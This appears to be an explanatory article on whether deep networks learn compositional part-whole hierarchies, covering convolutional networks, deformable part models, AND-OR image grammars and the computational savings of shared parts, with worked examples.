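# Do deep networks learn compositional part-whole hierarchies, and how would we know

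## What it means to represent a whole through its parts

In a part-whole hierarchy, a whole consists of parts, and those parts consist of smaller parts. A car has wheels, and a wheel has a rim and a tyre. Deep networks, the layered programs behind most current image recognition and language software, learn to recognise cars from example pictures, usually without anyone labelling the wheels. A common explanation is that early layers detect edges, later layers assemble the edges into wheels and windows, and the last layers assemble these into cars. If this is right, the network has learned a part-whole hierarchy from the pictures alone.

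An influential statement of the idea comes from a review of deep learning in *Nature* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015): "local combinations of edges form motifs, motifs assemble into parts, and parts form objects". This sentence describes images, and it supports a broader point that many natural signals have this layered composition and that deep networks exploit it. But a network could exploit the fact that cars have wheels without any internal record of a wheel. LeCun and colleagues are more careful when they describe the layers themselves. They write that the first layer typically represents edges and the second typically detects motifs, while the third "may" assemble motifs into combinations that correspond to parts of familiar objects.

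The claim that a network represents a car through its parts can mean simply that cars have parts, which nobody disputes. It can also mean that later layers respond to more complicated things than early layers do. A much stronger reading, which needs its own evidence, is that the network computes "car" from "wheel" and "window". By 2020 the online journal Distill was calling the idea that each neuron builds on the features below it the "original narrative of deep learning", and noting that some scepticism had grown about it.

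### What happens inside a network

A network takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many units, or neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function. The most popular choice in 2015 was to replace negative totals with zero:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

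*y* = max(0, *z*)

The output *y* is the unit's activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Activations change with every image, while the weights stay the same after training.

A training program sets the network's weights. It runs the network on labelled images, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The programmer doesn't specify features such as edges or wheels, so if a unit comes to respond to wheels, it does so because that helped reduce the error. A learned feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a combination of units, has come to respond to through training.

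In a convolutional network, each unit takes input from only a small region of the layer below, and the network applies the same set of weights at every position. This produces a map of where a feature appears. A wheel map, for example, would have high values wherever the image shows a wheel. Between some of these layers the network pools, typically by keeping only the highest value in each small neighbourhood. LeCun and colleagues explain that the features making up a motif can shift a little relative to one another, and pooling lets the network detect the motif anyway. Pooling discards some information about exactly where each feature was.

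Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches and turn each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Attention then updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of information from the other patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. The vector for a patch showing the front wheel can therefore include information about the rear wheel in the first layer, whereas an early unit in a convolutional network receives input only from its own neighbourhood. Language models process tokens, which are words or fragments of words, in a similar way and learn to predict the next one. In language models, the candidate wholes are phrases and sentences, and the parts are the words inside them.

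### Three things called a hierarchy

A feature hierarchy is the ordering of a network's learned features from simple in early layers to complex in later ones. It is easy to confuse with a part-whole hierarchy, in which the parts are themselves objects. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) distinguishes the two using the example of a house, which has a roof and walls, while the walls have windows and a door. To represent this part-whole hierarchy, the network has to separate the information about a particular window from the information about everything else in the scene, then relate the window to the wall through a general "is part of" relation that works for other objects too. A feature hierarchy requires neither step, so a late unit that responds to houses could combine simpler features such as brick texture, right angles and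 a strip of sky above a straight line, even though the sky is not part of the house.

A feature hierarchy is a property of the network, with its layers in the same order for every image, whereas a part-whole hierarchy describes a particular scene and sometimes depends on the viewer's purpose. Greff and colleagues point out that someone moving a stack of chairs to another room does best to treat the stack as one object, while someone counting the chairs needs to treat each one separately. A page of text can be divided into lines or into sentences, and neither division fits inside the other.

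The way one image or sentence divides into parts is its parse tree, and each image needs a different tree. Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, notes that a network cannot set aside a group of neurons for each node of the tree when an image arrives, because its wiring is the same for every image. He suggests that all the locations belonging to one part could instead carry nearly identical vectors, so that an island of matching vectors represents a node. A location on a nostril would share one vector with the rest of the nostril, a second with the rest of the nose, and a third with the rest of the face. Hinton presents this as an idea about representation and says he has no working system.

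In a taxonomy, or kind-of hierarchy, one category falls under another, as a poodle is a dog and a dog is an animal. Tversky and Hemenway (1984), in *Objects, Parts, and Categories*, use a sentence test to separate taxonomies from part-whole structures. "A dog is an animal" expresses a kind, and "a dog has a leg" expresses a part. The distinction matters for inference, because whatever is true of all animals is true of dogs, but what is true of a dog need not be true of its leg. *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* lists several psychological studies of category membership that mistakenly counted part-whole pairs as examples of it.

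Kinds and parts are related in people's thinking. Tversky and Hemenway counted how many of the attributes people had listed for everyday categories were parts. Parts made up 20% of the attributes for broad categories such as furniture, 64% for intermediate ones such as table, and 60% for narrow ones such as kitchen table. Tables and guitars differ in their parts, while two varieties of apple share a stem, core and skin but differ in qualities such as colour and crispness. A network that sorts apples by variety may therefore gain little from representing parts. If a network's activations place poodles near other dogs and dogs near other animals, that is evidence about how it represents kinds, but it doesn't show whether the network represents parts such as a dog's legs.

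### Parts in human vision

The idea that objects are recognized by their parts is older than deep learning, and much of it comes from the study of people. The best-developed version is the theory in *Recognition-by-Components* (Biederman, 1987) of how people identify objects at a glance. On this theory, the visual system first extracts edges, then splits the object where its outline turns sharply inward, and matches each piece to one of at most 36 simple volumes, called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, wedges and cones. Finally, it compares the arrangement of geons with arrangements in memory. Biederman likens geons to the speech sounds of English, where about 44 sounds are enough to build every word.

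Such a scheme should help with recognition in several ways. The edge properties that identify a geon, such as whether an edge is straight or curved and whether two edges are parallel, look much the same from most angles, so an object stays recognisable from a new viewpoint. Two or three geons in the right arrangement are often enough to identify an object, so a chair half hidden behind a table can still be recognised. A new model of chair can be recognised because its parts are familiar. People divide even nonsense objects into parts in predictable ways. Biederman shows a drawing of one, reports that people largely agree on its parts, and observes that after a while it starts to resemble a New York hot dog cart.

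The theory covers isolated objects with definite boundaries. It leaves out things like sand and water, which Biederman expects people to identify mainly by colour and texture. He also doubts that anyone picks out the individual bristles of a hairbrush before recognising the brush. The main competing account holds that people store templates of objects as seen from particular viewpoints. Biederman (2001), himself a party to the dispute, argued that later experiments supported the parts account. Because recognition without parts is at least conceivable, a network's success at recognising objects cannot by itself show that it uses parts.

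### Five requirements for a part-whole hierarchy

A network must meet five requirements before it makes sense to say that it represents a car through its wheels and windows. It can meet or fail each one largely independently of the others.

The most basic element is part coding, meaning that the network has an internal signal for the part. For example, a unit or combination of units is active when the image shows a wheel and inactive when it does not. This is hard to establish, because a signal that rises for wheels might be tracking dark curves against grey tarmac. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observe in *Zoom In* that debates about what networks detect lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". Single neurons can also mislead. *Zoom In* describes one in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 with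 about 10,000 neurons, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

Construction requires the network to compute its signal for the whole from its signals for the parts. A network might have a good wheel signal and still identify cars by their shiny paint and the road underneath. The best-known example of apparent construction is also from InceptionV1, where Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars. They concluded from the weights connecting it to earlier features that it responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In a hierarchy with more than two levels, the network must also compute the signals for the parts from signals for their own parts, such as the rim and tyre of a wheel.

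A network meets the requirement of reuse if it uses the same wheel signal for cars, lorries and bicycles. Much of the appeal of parts depends on reuse, since a system that has learned about wheels from cars should have less to learn about lorries. Hinton illustrates a drawback of sharing with a car headlight and an eye, which stand in a similar relation to the front of a car and to a face. A single signal for both cannot indicate whether the object is a car or a face. Using separate signals solves this problem but no longer captures what the two cases have in common.

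Arrangement means that the signal for the whole depends on how the parts are placed relative to one another. In Biederman's example, an arc attached to the side of a cylinder makes a cup, and the same arc attached to the top makes a pail. If a network's car signal depends on arrangement, it should drop when the wheels are on the roof, but it may not. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 detects dog heads through separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, which combine only at the end. They remark that the network could have used a simpler method and looked for a "jumble" of eyes, fur and snout.

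Representing how parts are arranged can make it harder to reuse them. In *Representing part-whole hierarchies in connectionist networks*, Hinton (1988) points out that a part-whole relationship involves three things: the part, the whole, and the role that the part plays in the whole. A plain connection between two units can't represent the role. His example is an early network for reading four-letter words, which needed a separate unit for H in each position and had to store the shape of an H separately for each one. This duplication required many extra units and connections, but it let the network read all four letters at once and keep track of their order. A convolutional network avoids storing separate copies by using the same weights everywhere in the image. It therefore has the same wheel detector at every position, but it may or may not use that detector for both cars and lorries.

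The last requirement is assignment, which means that the network represents which part belongs to which whole in an individual image. If one car stands partly in front of another and five wheels are visible, strong signals for "wheel" and "car" do not determine which wheels belong to which car. Greff and colleagues describe the same problem with fruit. If a network represents a scene only as a list of active features (red, green, apple, pear), it represents a red apple beside a green pear the same way as a green apple beside a red pear.

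A few imaginary networks show how these requirements come apart.

| How the imaginary network detects cars | Part coding | Construction | Reuse | Arrangement | Assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the image with stored pictures of whole cars | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Has a wheel signal, but goes by paintwork and road texture | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Adds up wheel and window signals found anywhere, and detects lorries from the same signals | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
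| Checks that wheels are below windows, but has a separate wheel signal for lorries | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Checks positions and shares one wheel signal among vehicles, but cannot sort out two overlapping cars | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A network that matches images against stored pictures of cars would pass a test of sensitivity to arrangement without having any signal for a wheel, because moving the wheels to the roof would spoil the match. Sensitivity to arrangement therefore counts as evidence for a part-whole hierarchy only alongside evidence that the network codes the parts and constructs the whole from them. A network that constructs the whole this way must code the parts, since it cannot compute anything from a signal it lacks.

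The InceptionV1 car neuron meets these standards fairly well. If the earlier features really are wheel and window detectors, it meets part coding and construction, and it meets arrangement at least roughly, by distinguishing top from bottom. Its weights do not show whether the wheel feature also helps detect other vehicles, or how the network would handle two overlapping cars. They also describe only one neuron in an old network, and confirming that the car signal depends on the wheel signal would take a causal intervention, an experiment that changes the wheel activity and measures the effect on the car signal. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer the network spreads its car signal over several neurons that mainly seem to detect dogs. They suggest that this saves neurons and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. Finding the whole car in that layer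 would mean looking for a pattern across neurons. The explicit part models that engineers built before deep learning, such as deformable part models and AND-OR grammars, do not require this search, because their designers wrote the parts and the relations between them into the model.

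## Deformable part models

A deformable part model detects an object by scoring how well an image matches a template for the whole object and templates for its parts, which can shift position for a penalty. The idea goes back to 1973, when Fischler and Elschlager described objects as rigid pieces joined by springs, which they called a pictorial structure. To find a face, a program looks for positions of the eyes, nose and mouth that match the photograph well without stretching the springs too far. For years few researchers used the method, partly because matching the pieces to an image took too much computation. In 2000, *Efficient Matching of Pictorial Structures* described this problem and offered a faster algorithm.

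Part models were also often less accurate than simpler detectors on difficult photographs. The winner of the 2006 PASCAL challenge, an annual contest in finding everyday objects in photographs, used a single rigid template for each kind of object. In *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models* (2010), Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues tried to close the accuracy gap by adding movable parts to that template. Their system won the challenge in 2008 and 2009. *A comprehensive overview of deep learning models for object detection from videos/images* (2026) still ranks it as the pinnacle of object detection before deep learning.

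### How the model scores an object

The detector first divides the image into small square cells, typically 8 pixels wide, and records how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each cell. These measurements, called histogram of oriented gradients (HOG) features, capture the edges of a wheel, for example, but largely ignore its colour and the lighting. A template, or filter, is a grid of weights that the detector lays over the cells. Its response at a given position is the weighted sum of the features underneath, the same calculation that a unit in a convolutional network performs before its non-linear step.

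Each model has one root filter, which covers the whole object coarsely, and several part filters, which cover smaller regions at twice the resolution. In a model of a face, the root filter might capture the outline of the head while the part filters capture the eyes, nose and mouth. Every part has an anchor, its rest position relative to the root. If the root is at position *p*₀ and the parts are at positions *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the score is:

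score(*p*₀, …, *p*ₙ) = *R*₀(*p*₀) + Σᵢ [*R*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ) − *c*ᵢ(*dx*ᵢ, *dy*ᵢ)] + *b*

*c*ᵢ(*dx*, *dy*) = *α*ᵢ*dx* + *β*ᵢ*dy* + *γ*ᵢ*dx*² + *δ*ᵢ*dy*²

Here *R*₀ is the response of the root filter, *R*ᵢ is the response of part filter *i*, and *dx*ᵢ and *dy*ᵢ measure how far the part has moved from its anchor. The deformation cost *c*ᵢ acts as the spring. Its squared terms penalize a long move much more than a short one, and training sets the four coefficients separately for each part, so some parts have stiffer springs than others. The constant bias *b* makes the scores of different models comparable.

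For each possible root position, the detector chooses the part positions that give the highest score:

score(*p*₀) = *R*₀(*p*₀) + Σᵢ max over *p*ᵢ of [*R*ᵢ(*p*ᵢ) − *c*ᵢ(*dx*ᵢ, *dy*ᵢ)] + *b*

A made-up car model has two parts, a front wheel and a window. At one root position, the root response is 2.0, and the bias is −3.0. Moving a part from its rest position lowers the score by 0.1 times the square of the distance in cells. Each part has a mediocre match there and a better one farther away.

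| Part | Response at rest | Response at the better match | Distance | Cost of moving | Net value of moving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front wheel | 1.0 | 2.5 | 3 cells | 0.9 | 1.6 | Move |
| Window | 1.2 | 2.4 | 4 cells | 1.6 | 0.8 | Stay |

The wheel moves because 1.6 is more than 1.0, and the window stays because 0.8 is less than 1.2. The total score is 2.0 + 1.6 + 1.2 − 3.0 = 1.8. If the detection threshold is 1.5, the detector reports a car and the positions of its wheel and window. If both parts were fixed at their anchors, the score would be 1.2 and the detector would miss the car.

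Each part is placed independently, since no term in the score links the wheel to the window. This makes the best placement easy to find, but the model doesn't penalize two parts for being farther apart than they could be on a real car, as long as each one stays close enough to its own anchor.

### Searching every position

A direct search would be slow. With *k* possible positions and *n* parts, the detector would have to try every position for each part at every root position, which takes time proportional to *nk*². With eight parts and 250,000 positions, that is 500 billion combinations.

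Felzenszwalb and colleagues avoid this by computing a new map for each part before they score any root. The map stores the best net value the part could contribute for each possible position of its anchor. In the example, the wheel's map would contain 1.6 at the wheel's anchor. To score a root position, they then only have to look up one number per part and add these numbers to the root response.

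A generalised distance transform fills in these maps. In a single row, each cell has an upside-down parabola above it, which peaks at the filter's response at that cell and falls away on both sides as the deformation cost grows. The new map follows the highest parabola at each point. Because the parabolas all have the same shape, any two cross only once, so a single sweep along the row can find the highest one everywhere. The algorithm sweeps the rows and then the columns. Once the filter responses are available, the total time is proportional to *nk*, or 2 million steps in the example above. On an eight-core desktop computer of the time, the full system took about two seconds per image.

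Shifting the parts can't turn a side view of a bicycle into a front view. To handle differences this large, the system uses a mixture of separate models for the same category, each with its own root and parts. The detector runs all of them and keeps the highest score at each position. Felzenszwalb and colleagues trained a two-model mixture for bicycles, in which one model covers side views and the other covers frontal and near-frontal views. Within each view, the springs still let the parts shift, so the side-view model can deform to match a bicycle doing a wheelie.

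### Learning the parts from boxes around whole objects

The training images have a box around each object but no labels for its parts. Labelling parts would be slow, and it isn't always clear what to label. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Object Detection with Deformable Part Models*, ask what the right parts of a sofa would be. They treat the position of each part and the choice of model within the mixture as latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that the training program has to infer.

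A support vector machine (SVM) is a standard method for learning weights that separate two classes of examples. The latent SVM extends it to scores that include a maximum over hidden choices. If *w* stands for all the weights in the model and *f*(*x*) for the best score over all placements in example *x*, training minimises:

½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σᵢ max(0, 1 − *y*ᵢ*f*(*x*ᵢ))

The label *y* is +1 for a box containing the object and −1 for a background patch. The sum penalises objects that score below 1 and background patches that score above −1, while the first term discourages large weights. The constant *C* sets the balance between the sum and the first term.

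Every placement of the parts on a background patch should score low. On its own, this requirement gives a convex problem, which means that gradual improvement can't get stuck at a poor solution. An object needs only one high-scoring placement, and because many different placements might do, the full problem is not convex. Training therefore alternates between two steps. The first uses the current model to find the best placement of the parts in each object, and the second holds those placements fixed while improving the weights. A single image can supply about 100,000 background patches, so training is concentrated on those the current model gets wrong or nearly wrong.

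This procedure can settle on a bad model if it starts from a bad guess. To build the starting model, the program first groups the boxes by their ratio of width to height and trains a root filter for each group. It then places rectangular parts one at a time over the regions where the root filter has its largest positive weights. Every model has six parts in the 2010 system and eight in the later version, whether the object is a horse or a bottle. Each part filter begins as an enlarged copy of the patch of root filter beneath it, and training then refines it. A part is therefore a region with distinctive edges, which may or may not match something people would name, such as a wheel.

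### Parts compared with alternative views

Felzenszwalb and colleagues tested how much each ingredient contributes by removing some of them and scoring how well the system finds people in the PASCAL 2007 photographs. Precision is the fraction of reported boxes that are correct. The score, average precision, summarises precision as the detector lowers its threshold to find more people. A perfect detector scores 1.

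| Root templates | Left or right direction inferred | Parts | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | No | 0.12 |
| Three | No | No | 0.30 |
| Three | Yes | No | 0.31 |
| Three | No | Yes | 0.36 |
| Three | Yes | Yes | 0.42 |

Using three templates for the whole person instead of one gave the largest single gain, 0.18. Adding parts to the three templates gave another 0.06. Letting the model infer whether a person faces left or right added 0.06 with parts but almost nothing without them. Without this option, each model must be symmetric, which probably hurts detailed parts more than a blurry outline of a body.

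Alternative views don't always matter more than parts. Many people in the 2007 photographs are cut off at various heights, for example by desks, and no amount of shifting will make a full-body template fit someone visible only from the chest up. But for people in the 2006 photographs, Felzenszwalb and colleagues found that a second template added nothing to the first, while parts raised average precision from 0.24 to 0.38. For cars in the same year, a second template raised average precision from 0.48 to 0.58, parts alone raised it to 0.55, and the two together raised it to 0.62.

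Another complication is that parts add finer detail as well as movement. In *How important are "Deformable Parts" in the Deformable Parts Model?*, Divvala, Efros and Hebert (2012) separated the two by keeping the high-resolution features and switching off the movement. They also replaced the six standard views per category with 15 groups of similar-looking images, clustered automatically. Averaged over the 20 categories in PASCAL 2007, the standard model with movable parts scored 32.3 out of 100. The 15 rigid templates scored 30.9 with fewer filters in total (30 instead of 54). Allowing parts to move within the 15 groups raised the score to 34.6.

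Movable parts still improved detection, but a larger collection of rigid whole-object templates could produce most of the same improvement. Movable parts helped with people and sofas, but not with potted plants, television monitors or trains. Similarly, a trained network that detects cars well in many positions might have learned either movable wheels and windows or many views of whole cars.

### Writing the model as a convolutional network

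Part models and convolutional networks looked like rival approaches until Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, rewrote one as the other. They took the detection algorithm and turned each of its steps into a network layer:

1. A convolutional layer applies the root filter and the part filters at every position, producing one map of responses per filter.
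2. A pooling layer performs the distance transform on each part's map. Ordinary max pooling is a special case in which moving is free within a small window and forbidden outside it. Here the cost rises smoothly, with coefficients that training can set.
3. A second convolutional layer adds each part's value at its anchor to the root response. Its filter, which they call an object geometry filter, has a single 1 for each part, at the part's anchor, and zeros everywhere else.
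4. A final layer takes the maximum over the different views in the mixture.

The network can compute the same scores as the original detector because the detection algorithm finishes in a fixed number of steps. Part models whose springs form loops usually need repeated rounds of approximation, so they have no exact equivalent in a network of fixed depth.

This construction proves that a convolutional network can implement a deformable part model, because it specifies layers and weights that do so. It doesn't show what a network learns when its weights are trained. A network of similar size could just as well store 15 rigid templates of whole cars. The ones and zeros in the geometry filter were also set by hand. Girshick and colleagues note that training could set those values instead, in which case the filter might no longer give each part one clear position.

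Their experiments provide more evidence about trained networks, though only indirectly. They replaced the hand-designed HOG features with features from the fifth layer of a network already trained to classify images, and kept that network's weights fixed. With HOG features, adding parts had raised average precision on PASCAL 2007 from 25.2 to 33.7 out of 100. With the learned features, adding eight parts raised it only from 43.3 to 44.4. The best version, which scored 45.2, had no explicit parts. It took the highest value of each learned feature in a small neighbourhood and then applied a root filter.

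Girshick and colleagues suggest that the fifth-layer features already act as a set of shared parts, and they show individual features that respond to cat heads, human faces or a quarter of a circle. This is plausible, but the small gain from explicit parts could have other explanations. Each of these features is computed from a region 163 pixels square, large enough to cover much of an object. Movable parts would also help less if a feature tolerated small shifts, whether or not it represented a part. Choosing between these explanations requires examining the features, as later studies of part detectors in trained networks did.

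Wan, Eigen and Fergus (2014), in *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model...*, found a similar pattern with a different design, which placed nine parts on a three-by-three grid. Parts added about 8 or 9 points with HOG features and 2 or 3 with learned ones. Training the network and the part model together let the features adapt, but parts still added 3.4 points. If the network could have fully replaced the parts, that gain should have shrunk towards zero.

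By then, networks without explicit parts were more accurate. R-CNN, which applies a convolutional network to candidate regions of the image, scored 58.5 on the same photographs in its strongest version, compared with 33.7 for the standard part model. Some later designers added movable parts back. The detector in *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network for Object Detection* (2017) divides each candidate region into parts that can shift, with a penalty for shifting. Its accuracy fell when the penalty was too low, and a penalty high enough to hold the parts in place removed the benefit of having them.

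### Which of the five requirements the model meets

| Requirement | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Part coding | Yes | Each part has its own filter, with a response at every position |
| Construction | Yes | The score for the whole includes the part scores, alongside the root response |
| Reuse | No | Each category, and each view within it, has its own part filters |
| Arrangement | Yes | A part loses value as it moves away from its anchor |
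| Assignment | Partly | Each detection lists its own part positions, but two detections can claim the same part |

Part coding holds only in that the model has a signal for each of its own parts, which need not be the parts a person would pick out. Construction also doesn't fully fit its definition, because the root filter scores the whole object directly, so a strong root response can make up for poorly matching parts.

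The lack of reuse is clearest with wheels. A car model and a bicycle model each learn their own wheel filters, and so do the side-view and front-view components of the same car model. As for arrangement, a car with its wheels on the roof would score badly, because the wheel filters would either incur a large penalty for moving to the roof or match poorly where the wheels should be.

The design also has a less obvious weakness in how it assigns parts to objects. The detector scores each root position separately, so it can count the same visible wheel toward two overlapping cars without penalty. To remove duplicate detections of one object, the system also discards any detection whose box lies at least half inside a higher-scoring one, which may delete the car behind.

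The hierarchy also has only two levels, so a wheel can be part of a car but can't have a rim as a part of its own. Every part in a model contributes to every score, so the only way to represent an object with a missing or optional part is to add another complete model to the mixture. For example, many of the training photographs of cats show only the face, and the system learned one model for faces and another for whole cats, with no connection between them. Felzenszwalb and colleagues looked at the system's 20 most confident errors for cats in the 2007 photographs, and all 20 were real cat faces, reported with a box too small for the cat. The researchers named two goals for future work, parts with parts of their own and parts shared between objects, and saw grammars as the way to achieve both.

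## AND-OR grammars

A grammar for English has rules that build sentences from phrases and phrases from words. An image grammar has similar rules that build scenes from objects and objects from parts. Researchers pursued this idea in the 1960s and 1970s, then largely dropped it for about 25 years. Zhu and Mumford set out a modern version, the AND-OR graph, in *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (2007). Unlike the deformable part model, it lets parts have parts of their own and lets different objects share parts.

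The graph has three types of node. An AND-node breaks a thing into its components, an OR-node lists alternative forms of a thing, and a terminal node is a small template that the program compares directly with the image. Part of a car grammar might look like this, where the dot means "together with" and the bar means "or":

side view → body · front wheel · rear wheel

front wheel → steel wheel | alloy wheel

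Sideways links between components describe how they fit together. In Zhu and Mumford's grammar for clocks, one link gives the hands a common hinge, another centres the frames on the same point, and a third places the numerals around the dial. Sentence grammars can use word order for much of this, but an object's parts can lie in any direction from one another.

Choosing one alternative at each OR-node, from the top down, produces the parse graph of a single image. A parse graph is a parse tree with the sideways links added. One clock's parse graph might have two hands and Roman numerals, while another's has three hands and no numerals. A missing part is one more alternative at an OR-node, whereas a deformable part model needs an additional model for it. The bottom pieces of a parse graph and the relations between them form a configuration. Zhu and Mumford define a category as the set of all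 valid configurations that its AND-OR graph can produce.

An AND-OR grammar can store a wheel once and use it for both cars and trucks. In a parse graph, each wheel in the image gets its own node, so the graph shows which wheel belongs to which vehicle.

Any node can also end in a template instead of being divided further. The same grammar can therefore describe a nearby car through its parts and a distant car as a single piece, since the distant car may be only a few pixels with no distinguishable wheels.

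### Counting configurations

A car grammar might have three views, each with four parts, and each part might come in five forms. Each view then allows 5⁴ = 625 combinations, so the grammar allows 3 × 625 = 1,875. A system that stored whole cars would need a template for each one. If all three views share the same parts, the graph needs only 20 terminal nodes, one for each form of each part, plus eight other nodes. Real views share less, since a wheel looks very different from the front than from the side, but even with no sharing between views the grammar would need only 60 terminal nodes.

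Adding levels makes the difference much larger. Zhu and Mumford give an example with two levels of AND-nodes and two of OR-nodes, where each of these nodes has three branches. It has 121 nodes in total and can produce 531,441 configurations, although some may be duplicates.

The sideways links can rule out unwanted combinations. If two of the four car parts are the front and rear wheels, and a link requires them to have the same form, the total drops from 1,875 to 3 × 5³ = 375.

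Given these numbers, grammars might learn from few examples. Five photographs per view could, in principle, show every form of every part once, and the grammar would then cover hundreds of cars that were not in the photographs. This works only if the parts combine freely, apart from the restrictions in the links.

### Assigning probabilities

Some configurations are much more common than others, so the grammar assigns each parse graph *g* a probability:

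*p*(*g*) = exp(−*E*(*g*)) / *Z*

*E*(*g*) = Σ *λ*(choice at each OR-node) + Σ *λ*(appearance of each part) + Σ *λ*(relation on each link)

The energy *E* is low for likely parse graphs and high for unlikely ones, and the constant *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each *λ* is a function fitted separately during training. For an OR-node, it is the negative logarithm of each alternative's frequency in the training examples. Without the other two sums, the probability of a parse graph is therefore the product of these frequencies.

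The relation terms account for choices that tend to occur together. Suppose steel and alloy wheels are equally common, and the front and rear wheels each have their own OR-node. With frequencies alone, the grammar would give half of all cars mismatched wheels. A link that adds 3 to the energy of each mismatched car multiplies its weight by *e*⁻³, or about 0.05. About 5% of cars then have mismatched wheels, while steel and alloy remain equally common overall.

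To learn the relation terms, the program repeatedly generates examples from the current grammar, compares them with real ones, and adds the relation on which the two sets differ most. In Zhu and Mumford's clock example, the first batch, generated from choice frequencies alone, had the right parts in the wrong places. The clocks became more realistic as the program added relations for position, size, the hinge between the hands, and which parts contain which. A network that recognised the parts of a clock but ignored their arrangement would accept the first batch as clocks.

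### Parsing an image

Parsing an image *I* means finding its most probable parse graph, which is the graph *g* that maximises *p*(*I* | *g*) × *p*(*g*). The first factor measures how well the graph accounts for the pixels, and the second is the graph's probability under the grammar.

There are far too many possible graphs to try each one, so the program has to build up a good one from partial evidence. Yang, Wu and Zhu (2009), in *Evaluating Information Contributions of Bottom-up and Top-Down Processes*, distinguish three sources of evidence for a node:

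- The alpha process detects the node directly from image features, such as a whole face from its overall appearance.
- The beta process assembles the node from its children, such as a face from eyes, a nose and a mouth.
- The gamma process predicts the node from its parent, such as a mouth from the position of the face.

Zhu and Mumford illustrate the last two with a partly hidden bicycle. The program first finds two circles that could be wheels and takes them as evidence for a bicycle. It then predicts where the frame should be, trying both directions because either wheel could be the front one, and keeps the prediction that best matches the edges in the image. The seat and handlebars are hidden, so it fills them in by sampling likely positions from the grammar.

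The program keeps one list of weighted guesses for each node and another of the guesses it has accepted. When it accepts a guess, it lowers the weights of competing guesses that cover the same part of the image. This addresses a weakness of the deformable part model, which could count one wheel fully toward two different cars.

The most useful process depends on the object. *A Numerical Study of the Bottom-Up and Top-Down Inference Processes* (2011) measured each process separately by blocking the other two. Direct detection worked better for whole faces than for eyes, noses and mouths. For rectangles and for junctions where lines meet, assembly from children worked much better than direct detection. The relative usefulness of the processes also changed with the object's size and how much of it was hidden. Combining all three gave the best results. A system can therefore contain a complete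 part-whole hierarchy and still recognise many faces without going through their parts.

### What part sharing saves

Sharing parts should also save computation, because a program that has already searched an image for legs can use the result for cows, horses and yaks. Yuille and Mottaghi (2013), in *Complexity of Representation and Inference in Compositional Models with Part Sharing*, worked out how much. In their model, each object has *H* levels, and each part consists of *r* subparts from the level below. The program searches *D* positions in the image at the bottom level. At each higher level, it multiplies the number of positions by a fraction *q*, since the subparts already record the fine detail. For every part at every position, it tries *C* arrangements of the subparts. If *m*ₕ is the number of different parts at level *h*, so that *m*_H is the number of objects, the main costs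 are:

without sharing: *m*_H × *D* × *C* × Σₕ *q*ʰ*r*ᴴ⁻ʰ

with sharing: *D* × *C* × Σₕ *m*ₕ*q*ʰ

Both sums run from level 1 to level *H*. Without sharing, the program repeats the full search for every object, whereas with sharing it searches for each distinct part once, however many objects contain it.

Suppose there are four levels, each part has two subparts, and the number of positions falls to a quarter at each level. The number of different parts grows fourfold per level, up to 256 objects. In units of *D* × *C*, the costs are:

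| Level | Different parts | Cost without sharing | Cost with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 512 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 64 | 1 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 1 |
| 4 | 256 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 585 | 4 |

A fifth level would raise the number of objects to 1,024. Computation would rise from 4 to 5 with sharing, and from 585 to 4,681 without it. In general, when the number of parts grows in proportion to 1/*q*ʰ, computation with sharing grows linearly with the number of levels, while the number of objects grows exponentially.

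The saving depends on this growth. Yuille and Mottaghi also looked at part dictionaries that an earlier program had learned from images. These grew quickly at the lower levels and shrank at the higher ones, and sharing still helped. But if the number of different parts falls at each level as quickly as the number of parts in a single object, sharing saves nothing on an ordinary serial computer. Yuille and Mottaghi think this could happen with surface appearance, where many different local patterns might reduce to a few summaries such as "fur".

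On parallel hardware, the bottom-up search closely resembles a neural network. One layer adds up the evidence for each arrangement of subparts, which acts as an AND, and the next takes the highest total, which acts as an OR. The network needs a copy of each part detector at every position, as in a convolutional network. The analysis covers the computation needed to use a known grammar, but not the number of examples needed to learn one.

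### Finding the parts automatically

One principle for deciding what the parts are comes from composition systems, an approach by Geman and others that Zhu and Mumford count as part of the same line of work. Bienenstock, Geman and Potter, in *Compositionality, MDL Priors, and Object Recognition*, start from an observation by Laplace. If letters on a table spell "Constantinople", we conclude that someone arranged them, because very few orders of those letters spell a word, even though every order is equally unlikely to arise by chance.

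Bienenstock and colleagues measure how strongly two pieces belong together by their binding energy:

binding energy = log₂ [*p*(whole) / (*p*(piece 1) × *p*(piece 2))]

It is large when the pieces occur together much more often than they would by chance, and it also measures how many bits a description saves by naming the whole. In a 256-by-256-pixel image, describing the positions of two black pixels separately takes 32 bits. If they are side by side, describing them as a horizontal pair takes about 16, ignoring the few bits needed to say what type of object it is. A part is worth adding to the vocabulary if it occurs often enough for these savings to outweigh the extra bits required by having another name.

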